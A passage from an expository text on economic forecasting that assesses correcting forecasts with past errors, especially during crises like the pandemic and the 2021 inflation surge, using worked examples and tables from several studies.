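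Seong and Lee do not test whether any of these gains is statistically significant, and the samples are tiny, with at most eight half-yearly outcomes in the first period and nine in the second. Before 2012 the bank published forecasts irregularly, so the state-dependent autoregression could start only in 2018 for forecasts one quarter ahead and in 2019 for those three quarters ahead. Its ratio of 0.67 therefore comes from about four forecasts and its ratio of 2.14 from about two. Seong and Lee warn against comparing the methods directly, because each method is missing different observations.

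The longer horizons also have a timing problem. In February 2021, the bank published a forecast for the second half of the year, three quarters ahead. As written, Seong and Lee's formula corrects that forecast with the error for the first half of 2021, which nobody could calculate until July. If they applied it that way, their results for two and three quarters ahead depend on information the bank did not yet have, and most of those results are poor anyway.

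In both the Korean and American inflation forecasts, the average error is near zero because long runs of errors in opposite directions cancel out, and an average of past errors works worst as a correction just after the direction changes. The Korean forecasts have one advantage, because anyone can see on the day of the forecast whether inflation is above the target, while a test on American errors needs years of data to show the direction of the bias. So far, the evidence for that advantage comes from very few forecasts. Croushore's corrections covered 153 quarterly surveys and still produced no significant gain.

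## Crises and one-off shocks

A crisis produces one large error, and the forecaster has to decide whether to add it to the next forecast while a one-off event and the start of a lasting change still look alike. Adding the error creates a second large error if the event does not recur, and so does ignoring it if the change lasts.

Suppose the error E is so large that ordinary chance misses hardly matter beside it. With probability p the next forecast will miss by E again, and otherwise it will not miss at all. Adding a fraction k leaves an error of (1 − k)E if the miss recurs and −kE if it does not, so

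average squared error = E² × [p(1 − k)² + (1 − p)k²]

If the last error, E, will either recur in full with probability p or disappear, adding a fraction k = p of it to the new forecast minimizes the expected squared error. Adding half of E always leaves a miss of E/2. This gives a lower expected squared error than adding nothing if p is above a quarter, and a lower one than adding all of E if p is below three quarters.

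Correcting for a shock that doesn't recur can add far more squared error than the correction removes in a normal quarter. If errors have an autocorrelation of 0.5, adding half of each one to the next forecast lowers the MSFE by a quarter of s², the error variance. After a one-off error of ten standard deviations, the same correction raises the next squared error by 25s² on average. Offsetting that increase takes 100 ordinary quarters, or 25 years.

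### The pandemic in the survey forecasts

Liu and Vasnev also report results for the Survey of Professional Forecasters with 2020–22 included. These are the relative RMSFEs one quarter ahead, again using the unpublished last error:

| | Half added, without 2020–22 | Half added, with 2020–22 | All added, without | All added, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.86 | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.47 |
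| GDP | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Industrial production | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| CPI inflation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.20 |

For unemployment, including the twelve pandemic quarters in the sample of 226 turned a 14 per cent gain into a 16 per cent loss. These figures imply that the correlation between successive errors was about 0.5 without those quarters and about −0.1 with them. The correlation can fall that far only if the pandemic quarters account for a large share of all the squared errors and their large errors tended to be followed by errors of the opposite sign.

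A simplified example shows how the forecast error can change sign. A panel expects unemployment of 4 per cent, but a lockdown raises it to 13, an error of +9. The panel then forecasts 13 for the next quarter, but businesses reopen and the rate falls to 9, an error of −4. Adding half the first error would have raised the second forecast to 17.5 and more than doubled the size of the error. The adjustment failed even though unemployment stayed high, because the panel had already raised its forecast too much in response to the news.

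Using the nowcast recovered part of the unemployment gain in ordinary quarters but made the pandemic result worse. With 2020–22 included, adding half of the panel's latest revision raised the RMSFE for unemployment by 26 per cent, and adding all of it raised the RMSFE by 67 per cent. For GDP, adding half the revision raised the RMSFE by 7 per cent, so a forecaster could not have achieved the table's 10 per cent gain at the time.

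By contrast, adjustment improved inflation forecasts from 2022 to mid-2025. Adding half of the last error cut the RMSFE by 30 per cent, and even adding all of it cut the RMSFE by 20 per cent. The correlation between successive errors was about 0.7, by a similar calculation. Forecasters repeatedly erred in the same direction, by amounts that shrank over time.

Leaving out the crisis quarters is reasonable when estimating a correction factor, because a few very large errors would otherwise determine it. But this doesn't give forecasters a rule to use during a crisis. A forecaster who stopped adjusting in 2020 would also have needed to know when to start again, and for which variables. A rule that ignores ordinary errors and corrects for very large ones, like the simple version of Bewley and Yang's approach, would have added nearly all of the 2020 unemployment error to the next forecast.

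### Absorbing the error and waiting for the next one

Another option is to treat the first large error as a one-off until a second one arrives. Castle and colleagues do this by adding a dummy variable, known as an impulse indicator, after a large error. It equals 1 in the month of the error and 0 in every other month, so the model fits that month exactly and the month does not affect the other coefficients.

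For the next forecast, this is the same as setting k = 0, but it also keeps an outlier from distorting the model's estimated trend. If the change lasts, the next forecast will miss by the full amount again.

That second miss is informative. The table gives the average next error, for a series without persistence, after a first error of E:

| What caused the first error | Indicator (nothing added) | Half added | All added |
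|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier or wrong figure | 0 | −E/2 | −E |
| Lasting shift in level | E | E/2 | 0 |
| New straight-line trend | 2E | 1.5E | E |

In the left-hand column, the next error identifies the cause directly. In the others, the forecaster has to allow for the adjustment first.

Castle and colleagues' study of British consumer prices shows how strong the signal can be. In April 2021 the price index was 0.7 per cent above the forecast, and the indicator for May then had a t-value of 5.4, where about 2.6 is significant at the 1 per cent level. The t-values were 3.5 and 5.3 for October and November 2021, and 7.9 and 8.0 for April and May 2022. None of these pairs of months looks like an outlier.

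Two errors are less useful for identifying what kind of change has happened. The two almost equal errors in 2022 resemble a shift in level, but the researchers replaced that shift with a curved trend, which then forecast well for more than a year. In their simulations, where the true trend was always straight, straight and curved trends were about equally easy to detect in the first few periods.

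If chance errors are normally distributed, a 1 per cent test gives a false alarm in about one month in 100, and two in a row with the same sign about once in 20,000 months. The main drawback of requiring two is the wait for the second error. This is only a month for monthly prices, but it is at least another quarter for quarterly GDP, and the crisis might be half over by then.

### The financial crisis as a guide to 2020

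The last error has no information about a crisis that has not yet reached the data. A forecaster who knows that a crisis has begun can instead use errors from an earlier one. *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery* (Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic, 2020) adjusts forecasts for the pandemic with errors from the financial crisis.

They forecast as if it were the end of April 2020, just before the first estimate of US GDP for the first quarter. They had twelve models, nearly all linking quarterly GDP growth to a monthly indicator, and six indicators to choose from. Industrial production had already fallen by more than 5 per cent in March. They ran the same models as if in autumn 2008 and recorded the errors for each quarter from the third quarter of 2008 onwards. They then added these errors to each model's forecasts, starting with the first quarter of 2020. The error for the third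 quarter of 2008 corrected that forecast, the next error corrected the forecast for the second quarter of 2020, and so on.

GDP shrank at an annual rate of 4.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2020, according to the first estimate. The table gives the average forecast for each indicator:

| Monthly indicator | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| Employment | 2.0 | 0.9 |
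| Credit spread | −0.4 | −2.9 |
| Stock market volatility | −0.3 | −4.7 |
| Purchasing managers' survey | 2.1 | −1.5 |
| Financial conditions index | 3.0 | −0.9 |

Five of the six forecasts improved, though all but one were still at least 1.9 points too high. The forecast that didn't improve used industrial production, the best indicator in the financial crisis. Models using it had been slightly too pessimistic about the third quarter of 2008, so adding their last error moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

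The corrected forecasts also agreed with one another much more closely. A single common factor explained 65 per cent of the variation among the uncorrected forecasts and more than 94 per cent after correction. Foroni and colleagues count this in the method's favour, but it follows largely from the arithmetic:

corrected forecast for 2020 = outcome in 2008 + (forecast for 2020 − forecast for 2008)

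If a model forecasts much the same path in both crises, the term in brackets is close to zero and the corrected forecast is close to what happened from 2008. All models that do this give nearly the same corrected forecast, whether or not the second crisis is like the first.

The pandemic was not like it. Foroni and colleagues applied the same correction to the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters:

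| Quarter of 2020 | Survey forecast, annualised growth | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.7 | −1.7 |
| Second | 2.1 | −7.4 |
| Third | 2.0 | −4.1 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | −0.6 |

GDP shrank at an annual rate of about 30 per cent in the second quarter and grew at more than 30 per cent in the third. The correction reduced a forecast error of more than 30 points by about 9 points in the second quarter, but increased an error of about the same size by 6 points in the third.

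The result was similar over whole years. The correction changed the models' median growth forecast for 2020 from −1.8 to −4.3 per cent, closer to the −3.5 that the BEA first reported. It lowered the 2021 forecast from 2.9 to 2.1 per cent, further from the 5.7 first reported. Nearly all the uncorrected models based on industrial production correctly forecast that GDP would return to its pre-pandemic level during 2021. After correction, they forecast the return for after the end of 2022.

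Foroni and colleagues chose their crisis because it also had very large shocks, a jump in uncertainty and interest rates near zero. They noted differences too, including a faster policy response and healthier financial conditions in 2020. They first published in June 2020, before second-quarter GDP figures were available, so this was a real-time test of the analogy, which proved useful for the downturn but misleading for the recovery.

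### The 1970s as a guide to 2021

Stevanović, one of the three, later applied the method to US inflation. His near-perfect forecast for 2021 depends on the period he borrowed from, 1978–79. When he tried every starting month from 1973 to 1980, those between September 1977 and April 1979 gave forecasts of 6 to 8 per cent, but those in 1974–75 gave negative forecasts, because inflation fell in the recession after the first oil shock. The good starting months are close together and all lead into the same surge in inflation, so they amount to one favourable episode.

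A forecaster who was sure only that the 1970s were the right decade could have averaged the errors over all 96 origins. This gave a forecast of 5.00 per cent, closing a little under half of the gap between the uncorrected 3.52 and the actual 6.93. The size of the correction also depends on the model. With three other simple time-series models, the averaged correction gave 5.1, 7.3 and 9.4 per cent.

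Annual averages hide large errors that cancel. The monthly forecasts Stevanović publishes allow a stricter comparison:

| Forecast for 2021 | Average for the year | RMSFE over the twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 3.52 | 4.3 |
| Errors of 1978–79, month by month | 6.83 | 3.3 |
| Average over 96 origins | 5.00 | 3.2 |
| Average error of 1978–79, same for every month | 6.83 | 2.7 |

Judged by month, the best of the four versions adds the average error from 1978–79, about 3.3 points, to each month's forecast. It was slightly better on this measure than the version that got the year almost exactly right. The month-to-month pattern of inflation in 1978 did not help predict the pattern in 2021, so copying it only added noise.

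Stevanović also tested the method on 1979, using forecast errors from 1973. The corrected forecast averaged 12.92 per cent, compared with 8.00 uncorrected and actual inflation of 12.45. But the correction raised the monthly RMSFE from about 4.6 to 5.2. Much of the increase came from August, when the correction added an outlier of almost 18 points from August 1973 and produced a forecast of 25.8 per cent, against actual inflation of 11.5.

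The match in 2021 was less close for related series than for consumer prices. For the price index of personal consumption expenditures, which covers much the same spending, adding the 1978–79 errors closed about half the gap between forecast and outcome. For five of the six producer price indices, it closed between a fifth and a half of the gap.

It is unclear whether a forecaster could have picked the 1970s in advance. Stevanović says he used them as a reference in May 2021, and that his forecasts were then far above any others available, but monthly inflation had already been above 6 per cent for two months. He also tried a version that chooses comparable periods automatically, by how fast oil prices were rising at the forecast origin. It gave 7.82 per cent for 2021. For 1979 it gave 7.71 per cent, lower than the uncorrected forecast, because oil prices were not yet rising quickly at the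 end of 1978.

### Weighting several past episodes

Choosing one earlier crisis puts all the weight on one analogy. The *postshock* package spreads it over several. The analyst supplies a set of past "donor" episodes, in the same series or others, and the software estimates how far each shock moved its series. The forecast is then

adjusted forecast = original forecast + weighted average of the donor effects

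The weights are normally positive and add up to 1. The software chooses them so that the weighted average of the donors resembles the present case on features the analyst has selected. Borrowing the errors of 1978–79 is the special case of one donor with a weight of 1.

The choice of weights can matter more than the decision to adjust. In the package's example, the unadjusted one-step forecast for the oil company ConocoPhillips is 39.1. There are five donor episodes, and matching gives a weight of 0.64 to one from November 2014, 0.36 to one from September 2008, and zero to the other three. This raises the forecast to 39.8. Weighting all five equally raises it to 44.7, an adjustment almost nine times as large.

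For simple autoregressive models, Lin and Eck derived conditions in 2021 under which such an adjustment lowers the expected error compared with no adjustment. The package's developers caution that these conditions do not automatically carry over to its other models. Lundquist and Eck applied the same idea to the volatility of a financial asset after the 2016 US presidential election, and found that it would have predicted the jump. Their study covers one event and also compares the method with an unadjusted forecast.

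Last-error adjustment cannot account for the shock at that stage, because the series has not yet produced an error from it. Once the first outcome arrives, the forecaster can compare the effect borrowed from an earlier crisis with the actual one. In 2020 the survey's forecast for second-quarter GDP growth was more than 30 percentage points too high, over three times the error borrowed from the financial crisis. When the BEA published the GDP figure at the end of July, forecasters could see that 2008 was a poor guide to the size of the shock, but not that the next error would have the opposite sign.
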